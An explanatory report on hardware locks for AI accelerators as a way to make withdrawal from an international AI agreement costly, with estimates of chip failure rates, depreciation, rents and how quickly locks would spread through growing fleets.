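# Chip ageing, fab construction times and how long hardware exit costs last in AI agreements

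## How a hardware lock makes it costly to leave an AI agreement

A hardware lock is a chip security feature that halts the chip, or limits what it can do, unless other parties keep approving its operation. AI governance researchers have proposed fitting such locks to the chips that train and run AI models, so that a state would lose something by leaving an international AI agreement. A state that withdrew would still own its data centres and chips, but the remaining members would stop approving the chips, and the chips would stop working. A state's exit cost is what it loses by withdrawing, compared with staying in. As of 2026, no such agreement is in force and no working prototype of the full lock exists, so the discussion concerns designs and estimates.

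### Accelerators, fabs and their suppliers

The chips in question are AI chips, or accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Their computing capacity is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. The largest data centres hold more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, or over $3 billion of chips at that price. A state's installed base is all the AI chips it has in working data centres at a given moment. Locks put at risk the part of the installed base that carries them.

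Very few fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers, can make accelerators. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a count of fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide that could make chips finer than 14 nanometres as of 2023, with TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States dominating advanced production. Chip design and manufacturing equipment are even more concentrated. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point to Nvidia in design and the Dutch firm ASML in equipment. ASML is the only seller of machines for EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest chip patterns. Newcomers are rare because each stage needs equipment and skills that take years to build up.

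Because of this concentration, a handful of manufacturers could put locks into nearly all new accelerators. This would hardly affect the rest of the electronics industry, since high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023. The concentration also means that if the agreement's members control the suppliers, a state whose accelerators stop working cannot simply order more. According to Aarne and Petrie (*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, 2025), no state had a full domestic supply chain for frontier chips when they wrote.

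### From licence to halt

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a security feature, built into a chip or attached to it, that can report on the chip's use or restrict it. Many proposed mechanisms only report. A lock restricts, and the simplest design for one is known as offline licensing. James Petrie worked it out in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), originally with smuggled chips in mind. With the details that O’Gara and colleagues add, it runs like this:

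1. The manufacturer stores an identity number in the chip, in memory that nobody can later rewrite. Beside it goes the licensing authority's public key, a number with which the chip can check the authority's signatures but cannot produce them.
2. The authority writes a licence: a short message with the chip's identity number, a serial number and an allowance of computation. It signs the message with a private key that it keeps to itself.
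3. On starting up, or when an earlier allowance runs out, the chip searches its own memory for an unused licence. Checking the signature catches forgeries. The identity number keeps an operator from copying one licence to many chips, and the serial number from using it twice.
4. The chip then runs normally while a meter counts down the allowance. Petrie would have it count clock cycles, which are fairly easy to track and roughly follow the amount of training work done.
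5. Once the allowance is gone and memory holds no new licence, the chip shuts down or slows. In a design from the research institute RAND that Ansari describes, it falls to 1 per cent of its computing performance.

The chip stops when a signature fails to arrive, without anyone sending a shutdown order, so a withdrawing state gains nothing by cutting its network cables. Ramiah and colleagues, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), would have a central authority renew the licences. It could then pause AI development by withholding them from chips already in use.

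Aarne and Petrie describe a more elaborate version, in which a second chip, the guarantee processor, sits beside the accelerator in a tamper-resistant enclosure and enforces rules about what the accelerator may compute. The rules arrive as signed firmware updates that expire, for example after three months by an onboard clock, or perhaps after one month for the earliest versions so that engineers can patch bugs quickly. If no new update or extension has arrived by then, the device locks down or falls back to a more restrictive baseline ruleset.

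The exit cost is much higher under a full lockdown than under a baseline. A baseline could permit any computation on small clusters, as well as running models that the authorities have approved as safe. A state that left under those terms could no longer train frontier models but could keep much of its everyday AI service going, whereas under a full lockdown it would lose that service too.

### Who has to sign

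The penalty also depends on how many signatures a renewal takes. Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration has a small set of approvers, most likely major states or blocs. All of them must sign new rules, but a smaller share, such as a majority, can renew the current ones. They also describe operating licences that need the signature of only one major state. This is meant to prevent abuse, since nobody could disable a country's chips unless all the major states agreed. But it also removes the exit cost for any state that holds a key, because that state could leave the agreement and keep signing licences for its own chips.

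Suppose that *n* states hold keys, the same rule covers everyone's chips, and a renewal takes *k* signatures. A state that leaves cannot renew its own chips alone if *k* is at least 2, and the remaining states can renew theirs without it only if *k* is at most *n* − 1. Meeting both conditions requires at least three key-holders. If the United States and China are the only signatories, they have to choose between *k* = 1, which lets a state that leaves keep renewing its own chips, and *k* = 2, which also lets it stop the other side's chips by withholding its signature. Under *k* = 2, both countries lose the use of their locked chips after an exit, and the advantage goes to whichever can replace them sooner.

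A third key-holder solves that problem but creates another. With three blocs and a two-signature rule, any two can threaten to let the third's chips lapse unless it makes concessions. Aarne and Petrie see this danger and expect major states to insist on having a veto. A state that fears being threatened this way may refuse to sign.

### Two kinds of agreement

Aarne and Petrie distinguish verification-based agreements from ruleset-based ones. In a verification-based agreement, the chips produce evidence of what they have been computing, which each state uses to show the others that it is keeping to the agreed norms. The hardware does not block any computation. If a state breaks the norms or stops providing evidence, the others retaliate by other means, which probably include dropping their own restraint. A state that leaves can use all its installed chips immediately, so any exit cost must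 come from how the other members respond.

A ruleset-based agreement builds its norms into the chips. An accelerator might, for instance, be unable to train a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks. Since no state can rewrite the rules alone, no state can suddenly abandon the agreement and keep its computing power. However, Aarne and Petrie note that a state able to produce its own semiconductors could leave gradually, by going back to making accelerators without the mechanism. How long the exit cost lasts depends on how quickly a state could do this. They see the slowness of such an exit as a benefit, because it gives the other states a chance to react. They also suggest that members could deliberately spread the chip supply chain so that no state or bloc can produce chips alone, which would prevent this kind of exit or at least slow it further.

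Aarne and Petrie think verification-based agreements would probably be more stable than rulesets, largely because of the risk of covert cheating. If one state secretly learned to defeat a ruleset's mechanism on its own chips, its rivals would remain bound while it raced ahead. Under a verification-based agreement, they could respond as soon as they detected the breach. However, a ruleset with expiring updates directly imposes a cost on a state that withdraws openly, which verification by itself does not.

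### The options in MIRI's draft treaty

The MIRI draft shows how a treaty might use locks or do without them. Under its agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt the development of artificial superintelligence. Article XV lets a party withdraw, after a notice period, if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The departing state must then hand over its larger chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. It also remains exposed to sanctions, sabotage or military strikes if it pursues dangerous AI.

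Most of this relies on the departing state's cooperation or on other states' willingness to use force. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty in their commentary on the article, with North Korea as their example: it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and carried on with its weapons programme in spite of sanctions. They go on to list stronger barriers that parties could add:

- Mutual kill switches. American and Chinese officials would install switches in each other's large chip clusters, and either country could shut off the other's clusters permanently.
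- Multilateral licensing. All new AI chips would carry locks that need approval from several parties to keep running, and after a withdrawal the others would stop approving.
- Siting in third countries. Key AI infrastructure would stand on the territory of other states, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew.

The draft adopts none of these options, which remain suggestions for parties who worry about withdrawals. According to the commentary, the draft "sticks to minimal deterrence methods".

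Multilateral licensing, permanent kill switches and siting chips abroad would work quite differently in a crisis. A lapsed licence is reversible, so the members could offer to restore the chips if the state came back, and that offer would keep some value for as long as the chips did. Once someone has used a permanent kill switch, nothing is left to bargain over, and each side has reason to fear that the other will strike first. Siting chips abroad needs little new technology, but it makes the owner depend on the host's goodwill even in years when nobody is thinking of leaving. Only multilateral licensing fits the definition of a hardware lock used here, and the exit-cost argument is mainly about it.

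### How ready the technology is

Some of the features a lock would need are already on the market. The H100 has secret keys fused into it at the factory, runs only firmware with a valid signature, and counts many of its own operations. Intel sells processors with functions that customers unlock by buying a licence. Engineers designed these features for chip owners who have little reason to attack them, but under a treaty the owner may be a government that could tamper with the chip in a lab.

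Ansari's April 2026 survey rates twenty governance mechanisms on a four-step scale from deployable to speculative. It rates off-switches built into the chip as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. It rates cryptographic control shared among several parties, which would make a lock multilateral, as speculative. Ansari also doubts that remote disablement is politically feasible, since many states will not accept others having such power over them.

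The most cited timetable comes from *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. Scher and colleagues use it to estimate that ideal solutions would take two to five years to develop, with less secure options available in months. In late 2025 they knew of no significant progress since the report, so they did not shorten the estimate. Getting the mechanism into enough new chips might take another four years, but they think retrofitting existing chips could take only one or two if inspectors already know where the chips are. Ansari draws slightly different figures from the same report, with eighteen months to four years of development followed by four years of deployment. If serious work began at the end of 2026, locks would be widespread on new chips between 2032 and 2035 by these estimates, and on retrofitted chips between about 2029 and 2033. In *Mechanisms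 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought engineers could design and test one type of retrofit more quickly, in under two years.

Even the longer estimates may be too short for an exit lock. The two-to-five-year figure assumes what Aarne, Fist and Withers call a covertly adversarial context, in which a capable state tries to break the mechanism but badly wants to avoid getting caught. A state that has announced its withdrawal can take thousands of chips apart in the open and spend whatever the attempt costs. The designs partly guard against this with enclosures that erase the chip's keys or blow its fuses when someone opens them. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across each accelerator, each able to halt a piece of essential circuitry. At fewer than 40,000 transistors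 each, 10,000 blocks would take up about half a per cent of the transistors in an H100. An attacker would have to defeat a great many blocks on every chip, which would slow physical tampering considerably, but a flaw in shared firmware could still unlock a whole fleet at once.

In late 2026, firms and legislators were working on tracking chips, a more modest measure than locking them. Nvidia now requires cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI computing to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their chips are, as Stanciuc (2026) reported on 30 November in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. The system covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). In Congress, the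 Chip Security Act would require exported accelerators to have a way to detect diversion. Negotiations over including it in the annual defence bill were still going on in mid-November, according to Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The chip industry's trade body had called the bill's tracking mandates potentially infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia staff privately told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Tracking shows an authority where a chip is but doesn't stop it running, so every accelerator that ships without a lock adds to the stock that a withdrawing state could go on using.

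### How long does the loss last?

If the locks exist, most of a state's accelerators carry them, and nobody finds a way to break them, the state's locked chips will be idle within one licence period of its withdrawal. That period is three months or less in Aarne and Petrie's example. The loss then shrinks for two reasons. First, the idle chips would have failed or fallen behind newer models anyway, so the state forgoes less each year. Second, the state can build fabs and make accelerators that need no signed licence. The loss ends when these and any unlocked chips it already has deliver as much computing power as the locked ones still would have.

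## How quickly AI chips fail, age and lose value

A common rule of thumb is that AI chips last three to five years. This mixes four measures: how often chips break, how long companies take to write off their cost, how fast their market price falls, and how far they lag behind new models. The annual loss ranges from less than 1 per cent to almost half, depending on the measure.

One formula makes the measures comparable. If a stock of chips loses output or value at a steady depreciation rate δ, the share left after *t* years is

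share left = e^(−δ*t*)

where e is about 2.718. For small rates, δ is practically the fraction lost in a year, so 0.01 means losing 1 per cent. Larger rates drift away from that reading, because each month's loss comes out of what remains and not out of the original total. At 0.2 a year the stock loses 18 per cent in twelve months, and at 0.5 a year it loses 39 per cent.

### How often chips break

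Accelerators seldom fail permanently. The clearest record for recent models comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois that uses Nvidia's A100 chips, released in 2020, and H100s, released in 2022. Both are GPUs (graphics processing units), the kind of accelerator that Nvidia sells. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, reports that Delta's operators replaced four of 448 A100s over 895 days and two of 608 H100s over 146 days. The annual replacement rate was therefore 0.36 per cent for the A100 and 0.82 per cent for the H100. With only two H100 replacements, the true rate for that chip could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.1 and 3 per cent.

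Delta's chips also did less work than chips in a commercial AI data centre usually do. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, put average utilisation at about 51 per cent for the A100s and 20 per cent for the H100s, which were still new. However, harder use does not seem to make chips fail much more often. According to Zeoli, Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 of Nvidia's older V100s at over 80 per cent utilisation for five and a half years, and only 0.4 per cent of them recorded a double-bit error, a serious memory fault that the chip can detect but cannot correct. That figure does not cover other types of fault. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster from 128 second-hand V100s and lost one GPU, or 0.8 per cent, in a year of continuous operation, although they had stress-tested the cards beforehand and removed the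 weak ones.

Chips have errors far more often than they fail permanently. Cui and colleagues counted 63,253 errors on Delta's A100s and similar chips in 855 days. More than half were memory errors of a single type, and over 90 per cent of those came from a few GPUs. Operators could clear most errors by resetting the GPU or rebooting its server, and the average server was available 99.5 per cent of the time.

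The most quoted failure rate for AI chips, 9 per cent a year, comes from mistaking interruptions for permanent failures. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days. It traced 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the processor. Those 220 events are equivalent to about nine a year for every hundred chips. But as Zeoli points out, Meta was counting interruptions to the job, and it did not have to replace a card each time. The training run needed all its chips at once, so a fault in one stopped the rest. Most memory faults go away once the chip has switched to a spare row of memory and restarted. The same card can therefore stop a run several times and still work for years afterwards.

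An even gloomier claim, that busy AI chips last one to three years, comes from one unnamed Alphabet architect quoted in an investor's post. Tom's Hardware reported the claim but could not confirm who the person was. Large operators report much longer lives. Goedecke notes that Google says it has eight-year-old TPUs, its own AI chips, running at full utilisation, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. Clouds do eventually withdraw old models. Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, after about nine years, and Microsoft's Azure had retired the V100 a year earlier, after eight, but according to Zeoli, neither company did so because the chips had stopped working.

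### Why one estimate is thirty times higher

*GATE* (2025), a model of AI's economic effects built by the research group Epoch AI, uses a depreciation rate of 0.3 a year for computing hardware. The rate is based on GPU failures in Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs that Oak Ridge ran from 2012 to 2019. Titan's GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, and *GATE* takes the inverse of that time and rounds it down. At that rate, a state would lose more than three-quarters of its chips to breakdowns within five years.

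Titan was an unusual machine. Its two main types of GPU failure were both signs of failing resistors on the circuit boards, according to *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023). *Scalable Structural Estimation of Networked Infrastructure* (2026) describes how otherwise identical GPUs had different risks of failure because temperature varied with height in the cabinets. *GATE* itself mentions that the GPUs Oak Ridge installed in 2017 to replace failing ones lasted much longer.

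The 2.8-year figure has a bigger problem than the resistors. It seems to average only the GPUs that failed, which would leave out the large majority that were still working when Oak Ridge switched the machine off. In the cleaned records that *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses, 4,220 of 19,319 GPUs (about 22 per cent) had a first failure in nearly seven years. If every GPU had been in place throughout, that would be between 3 and 4 per cent a year. Some were there for less time, so the true rate was somewhat higher, but still far below 30 per cent.

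This method would give a rate of about 0.3 for almost any reliable machine observed for seven years, because the result depends mostly on how long the machine ran. Suppose chips fail at a steady 1 per cent a year. The few that fail during the seven years will do so at every age from nought to seven, with an average of about 3.5 years, and the inverse of 3.5 is 0.29. Titan still shows that a bad component can raise failures to several per cent a year. For chips without such a defect, the Delta and V100 data support a physical failure rate of about 0.01.

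### How long companies take to write chips off

A company that buys a chip spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it. Nearly all owners of AI chips use the straight-line method, which charges the same amount every year. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip with a four-year life, which adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses. Assuming an eight-year life instead halves the annual charge without changing the chip or what the company paid for it.

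The big buyers write off their hardware over five or six years. Alphabet and Microsoft were both using six by 2023, according to theCUBE Research, though Microsoft's filing gives only a range of two to six years for its equipment. Amazon shortened the life of its servers from six years to five in January 2025 because AI technology was moving faster, while Meta lengthened its own from five years to five and a half, according to a set of online research notes titled *GPU Useful Life*. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *The Second Contract* that the credit agreements of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, use six years with no allowance for resale value. Schedules of five to six years write off between 17 and 20 per cent of the original price each year.

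Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the 2008 housing crash, says these lives are too long. He estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and called the practice one of the most common frauds of the modern era, as Fortune (2025) reported. He puts the chips' economic life at two or three years, according to Park Ji-eun (2026) of the Korean outlet iNews24. That would mean writing off between a third and a half of the cost each year.

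Nvidia's answer to such critics is that when chips are no longer good enough to train the newest models, their owners use them to run finished models or for general scientific computing. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, a December 2025 post by the lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar, accepts this logic but doubts that there is enough demand for old chips. He argues that their buyers are few compared with the number of chips Nvidia sells each year, and that a new generation arrives before they have absorbed the last one. But Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein quoted by Park, dismissed the idea that GPUs are broken and useless after three years and said that old ones were earning very good profits. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in November 2026 that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer.

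Much of this dispute is about timing. Zeoli estimates the earnings of an H100 bought for $40,000 in late 2023, including its share of the server and network. Rented out 70 per cent of the time, it would have earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. If rents then hold at their 2026 level, it will earn about $12,000 in each of the next three years. The chip therefore pays for itself within two years and is still profitable in its sixth, so Burry's critics are right about how long chips stay useful. But Burry also has a point, because straight-line depreciation over six years charges $6,667 every year, while the chip's annual earnings fall by more than half between the first year and the third.

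None of these schedules measures ageing directly. Rajgopal stresses that a chip still working does not prove its owner chose the right accounting life for it. In the same month, Amazon shortened its schedule and Meta lengthened its own, which cut Meta's reported expenses by $2.9 billion. An accounting life is best read as management's guess at how long a company with access to new chips will want to keep its old ones.

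### What the market pays for old chips

Rents show what an hour of an old chip's work is worth to somebody who could rent a newer one. In the summer of 2023, during a severe shortage, renting an H100 cost more than $8 an hour. According to Zeoli, the spot price, for immediate use, fell to $4.77 by mid-2024 and $3.60 by early 2025, and one-year contracts reached a low of $1.70 in October 2025. One-year contract prices then rose 38 per cent in five months, to $2.35 by March 2026, and the spot price was $2.75 in mid-September.

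From the 2023 peak to September 2026, H100 rents fell by about 28 per cent a year. Much of that fall was due to the end of the shortage, and from early 2025 rents fell by only about 15 per cent a year. Amazon began renting out the A100 at $4.10 an hour in 2020, and six years later it rented for between $1.02 and $1.58. Zeoli calculates this as a decline of 18 per cent a year, or a δ of 0.2. The 2020 figure was one company's list price and the later ones come from a wider market, so some of the drop may reflect cheaper sellers.

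Kshirsagar took the low rents of late 2025, $2.10 an hour for an H100 and $1.35 for an A100, as a sign that old chips were close to worthless. He argued that customers were paying little more than the cost of keeping the machines on. Zeoli's figures contradict this. He puts the cost of power and data-centre space for an A100 at about $0.40 an hour, and a six-year-old chip earns three times that. CoreWeave also announced a contract in August 2026 for A100 capacity that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* attributes this to power constraints and to existing data centres that suit older hardware.

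Second-hand prices fall faster than rents. Cao and colleagues collected eBay prices for two Nvidia chips and fitted a curve to each:

*P*(*t*) = *P*₀ · e^(−(*t*/τ)^β)

Here *P*₀ is the launch price, *t* is the chip's age in months, τ sets the timescale, and β determines whether the fall speeds up or slows down. A β of 1 gives the steady decline of the earlier formula, and a β above 1 means the chip loses value faster as it ages. For the V100 they found τ = 48.3 and β = 2.43, and for the A100 τ = 61.7 and β = 4.66.

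The V100 sold for $10,000 in 2018 and about $60 in March 2026, a loss of 99.4 per cent. The 40-gigabyte A100 fell from $12,000 in 2020 to $1,900, a loss of 84 per cent. Over their whole lives, the V100 lost an average of 48 per cent of its value a year and the A100 lost 27 per cent. At five years old, according to the fitted curves, the V100 had kept 18 per cent of its launch price and the A100 about 42 per cent. The early part of both curves is uncertain because data centres sell few of these chips before they are three or four years old.

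The gap between rents and prices arises because a renter pays for one hour of a chip's use, while a buyer pays for what the chip can earn over all its remaining hours, after running costs. As a chip ages, each hour earns less and fewer profitable hours remain, both of which lower its price. Rents are therefore a better guide than prices for a state that wants to know how much work its chips would still have done.

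### How far chips fall behind new ones

A chip that runs exactly as it did on its first day still loses ground as faster ones appear. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, measured progress from the mid-2000s to 2025. For FP16 arithmetic, which handles numbers in 16 bits and is common in AI work, they found that speed doubles every 1.43 years. A chip that was the fastest available when new therefore has this share of the frontier's speed at age *t*:

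relative speed = 2^(−*t*/1.43)

Halving every 1.43 years leaves 23 per cent after three years and 9 per cent after five. The equivalent δ is ln(2)/1.43, or 0.48 a year.

Memory has improved much more slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the amount of memory on a GPU, and the speed at which the processor can read it, double only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At that rate, a chip has about 54 per cent of the memory and reading speed of a frontier chip after three years and 36 per cent after five, which gives a δ of 0.2. Running a finished model often consists largely of fetching it from memory, and on recent chips the arithmetic units tend to be idle until the data arrives. An old chip with enough memory for the model therefore falls behind more slowly at serving users than its arithmetic speed suggests.

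The 1.43-year figure, which corresponds to growth of 62 per cent a year, is also near the top of the range. Del Sozzo and colleagues say that some earlier analyses found growth 26 to 37 percentage points lower, which would put δ between about 0.2 and 0.3. They attribute the gap partly to how those studies treated tensor cores, circuits specialised for AI arithmetic that Nvidia introduced with the V100's generation in 2017. The trend may not continue at the same speed, because chip designers could make the gain from introducing tensor cores only once. FP16 speed rose from 125 trillion operations a second on the V100 to 2,250 trillion on the B200, whose generation Nvidia introduced in 2024. That is an 18-fold increase in seven years, or a doubling about every 1.7 years. A δ of 0.5 is therefore a reasonable but slightly pessimistic upper value for relative ageing.

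### Ageing when there is nothing newer to buy

Rajgopal distinguishes between a chip's resale price and its value in the owner's own operations. For most companies the two are linked, because a firm that can buy a better chip has little reason to keep a poor one. Old chips sell cheaply on an open market because the same money and electricity buy more computing from new ones. A state that has withdrawn and is cut off from new accelerators must choose between an old chip and none, so the resale price no longer reflects what the chip is worth to it.

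One-year rents for the H100 rose by 38 per cent between October 2025 and March 2026 because demand had outgrown supply, even though the chip was ageing and newer rivals were already on sale. A state under an embargo would face a much worse shortage. Depreciation rates based on open-market prices or rents therefore probably overstate how fast chips would lose their usefulness to that state.

Owners who cannot freely replace their hardware already keep it for a long time. Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026) report in *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* that GPUs at Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, spend five or six years in intensive use, busy 85 to 94 per cent of the time, and then several more years on lighter work. The paper's carbon accounts assume a total life of ten years.

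The cluster of second-hand V100s shows that chips with very little resale value can still do useful work. Cao and colleagues wrote software to spread a model across many weak GPUs. On a small model with 8 billion parameters, their 128 cards, worth under $8,000 in all, processed text 3.6 times as fast as a single B200 costing $75,000. On a 70-billion-parameter model, the cards ran at only 4 per cent of the speed of eight B200s, and the electricity for the same amount of text cost about 40 times as much. The old chips would therefore be adequate for a state that had spare power and wanted to keep modest AI services running, but a poor substitute if it needed to run very large models for millions of people. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for openly downloadable models already helps to keep older GPUs in use. A state that had withdrawn from an agreement could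 still run any of these models it had copied.

Isolation also speeds up ageing in some ways. Economic models other than *GATE* usually leave out breakdowns because someone else pays for them. For example, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) excludes hardware failure from its depreciation rate on the grounds that Nvidia repairs or replaces faulty GPUs under warranty. A state that had left the agreement would have no warranty, so it would have to rely on spare parts and local repairs for any chips it could still run, either because they never had locks or because it had broken the locks.

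How much this matters depends on which parts fail. If 1 per cent of GPUs fail each year, a state that sets aside one chip in ten as a spare could keep the rest of its fleet at full strength for about a decade. Cao and colleagues kept a reserve of that size. But their cluster lost five CPUs and two network cards in the year as well as one GPU, and counting all eight failures against 128 GPUs gives an annual rate of 6.25 per cent. CPUs and network cards are easier to obtain than accelerators. A hidden defect like the one in Titan's resistors would be harder to deal with, because it would keep destroying several per cent of the chips each year and no manufacturer would supply corrected boards. Even at a loss of 6 per cent a year, about three-quarters of the chips would still work after five years, so the chips would wear out much more slowly than their rents fall.

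Software support for chips ends before the hardware wears out. In August 2025, Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from its CUDA programming software, eight years after introducing that generation. The old version still works, and a capable state could maintain it or write its own, as Cao and colleagues partly did. This would take engineers' time, and adapting new models to chips they weren't designed for would take a growing amount of work. There are no good data on how much output a large fleet would lose from lack of support.

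The high rate applies when chips are valued by the advantage they give over rivals. If a government values AI mainly for military or economic advantage over states that remain in the agreement and keep buying new chips, five-year-old chips are worth little to it even in perfect condition, and their loss would matter less over time. But an agreement that slowed the development or production of new chips would also slow this relative ageing, so the idle chips would remain a serious loss for longer.

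### Low, middle and high rates

This gives three rates of loss. The low rate, 0.01 a year, is based on how many chips still work. It suits measuring how much raw computing power the lock has taken away, since a five-year-old H100 is still one H100-equivalent. The high rate, 0.5, is based on arithmetic speed relative to the newest chips and suits a state that cares only about keeping up. The middle rate, 0.2, matches the A100's rents, roughly matches the first-year charge in the companies' accounts, and happens to match the rate at which memory falls behind. For a state cut off from suppliers, it is a compromise because it is too fast for chips that cannot be replaced and too slow if rivals are advancing quickly. All three rates describe single chips, and the loss across a fleet also depends on how new its chips are.

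| Depreciation rate | What it follows | Left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 0.01 a year | Chips still in working order | 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| Middle: 0.2 a year | Rental value on an open market | 82% | 55% | 37% | 14% |
| High: 0.5 a year | Speed relative to the newest chips | 61% | 22% | 8% | under 1% |

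## How growth and renewal change what a lock holds

A state's installed chips vary in age, and in a fast-growing fleet most are young. This mix of ages affects both how much of the fleet a lock can stop and how much service the state loses when it does.

### How fast computing capacity grows

The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing much faster than it wears out. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the stock had tripled within the year. Some of these chips were still waiting to be installed. If the wait was three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running, and if it was six months, about 12 million were.

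Growth has since slowed a little. Capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant, and it thinks they may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

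Most of the recent growth comes from better chips. Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates imply that computing power sold rose 2.9-fold between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, while the number of chips rose by only about 20 per cent. Performance per dollar has improved by 49 per cent a year since 2023, so the capacity sold each year would rise by about half even if spending on chips stayed flat. The examples below therefore use growth of 50 per cent a year as a cautious case and 150 per cent (2.5-fold) as the recent pace.

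### How locks spread through a fleet

Chips sold before an agreement takes effect have no lock. Suppose that every chip sold afterwards has one and that no old chip retires. If the fleet's capacity grows by a fraction *g* each year, the share of it under lock after *n* years is

locked share = 1 − 1/(1 + *g*)^*n*

The unlocked capacity stays the same while the total grows. At 50 per cent growth a year, the fleet is 2.25 times its original size after two years, so the old, unlocked chips make up 44 per cent of it and the locked ones 56 per cent. After three years the locked share is 70 per cent.

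Without growth, locks spread only as owners replace old chips. If chips serve for six years and their ages are evenly spread, a sixth of the fleet retires each year, and the locked share is 33 per cent after two years and 50 per cent after three. A fleet that is both growing and retiring its old chips fills with locks slightly faster than the formula gives. For a service life of *L* years and a steady growth rate, the formula becomes

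locked share = (1 − (1 + *g*)^(−*n*)) / (1 − (1 + *g*)^(−*L*))

| Fleet | Locked after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth, six-year lives, ages evenly spread | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| 50% growth, no retirements | 33% | 56% | 70% |
| 50% growth, six-year lives | 37% | 61% | 77% |
| 150% growth, no retirements | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| 150% growth until the agreement, then none, six-year lives | under 1% | 2% | 6% |

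Past sales suggest that the faster cases are realistic. If every accelerator sold from October 2023 had carried a lock, about 94 per cent of the computing power sold between the start of 2022 and September 2025 would have been in chips with locks, based on Epoch AI's estimates. The true share would be a little lower, because the data leave out chips sold before 2022 and some manufacturers' sales before 2024.

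The last row of the table assumes that the agreement stops the growth, as a treaty meant to restrain AI might well do by capping each state's total computing power. New chips would then come in only as old ones retired, and a fleet that has been growing 2.5-fold a year has very few chips near the end of their lives. Only 6 per cent of the fleet would be under lock after three years, and 40 per cent after five. Under a cap, the penalty for leaving would depend almost entirely on fitting locks to chips already in use.

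Aarne and Petrie suggest that retrofitting might begin with a census of existing chips, based on chipmakers' records and any government registries, after which owners would send some of the chips back to have locks added. If half of the old capacity received locks, the locked share after two years of 50 per cent annual growth would be 78 per cent instead of 56.

A census would find most chips easily because so few companies own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies hold over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The chips it missed would tend to matter most for enforcement. Epoch AI estimates in an April 2026 report, listed on its *Geopolitics of AI* page, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the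 computing power in the country. Aarne and Petrie also accept that it would be hard to prove that a government had no secret data centres.

States could also buy more unlocked chips before the deadline. If a state whose fleet grows by 50 per cent a year bought a year's worth of chips early, the locked share of its fleet after two years would fall from 56 per cent to 33 per cent, a delay of one year. Suppliers already selling everything they make could not serve many such buyers at once. The rule would also have to specify whether it applies to chips when they are sold or when they are installed. If it had applied to sales from the end of 2025, some 4 million H100-equivalents that were sold but not yet running could still have gone into data centres without locks.

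A state loses relatively little by leaving before the locks have spread. If its computing power grew by 50 per cent a year, a state that withdrew after one year could keep two-thirds of that power running, although on its oldest chips. A state with doubts about the agreement therefore has a reason to leave early.

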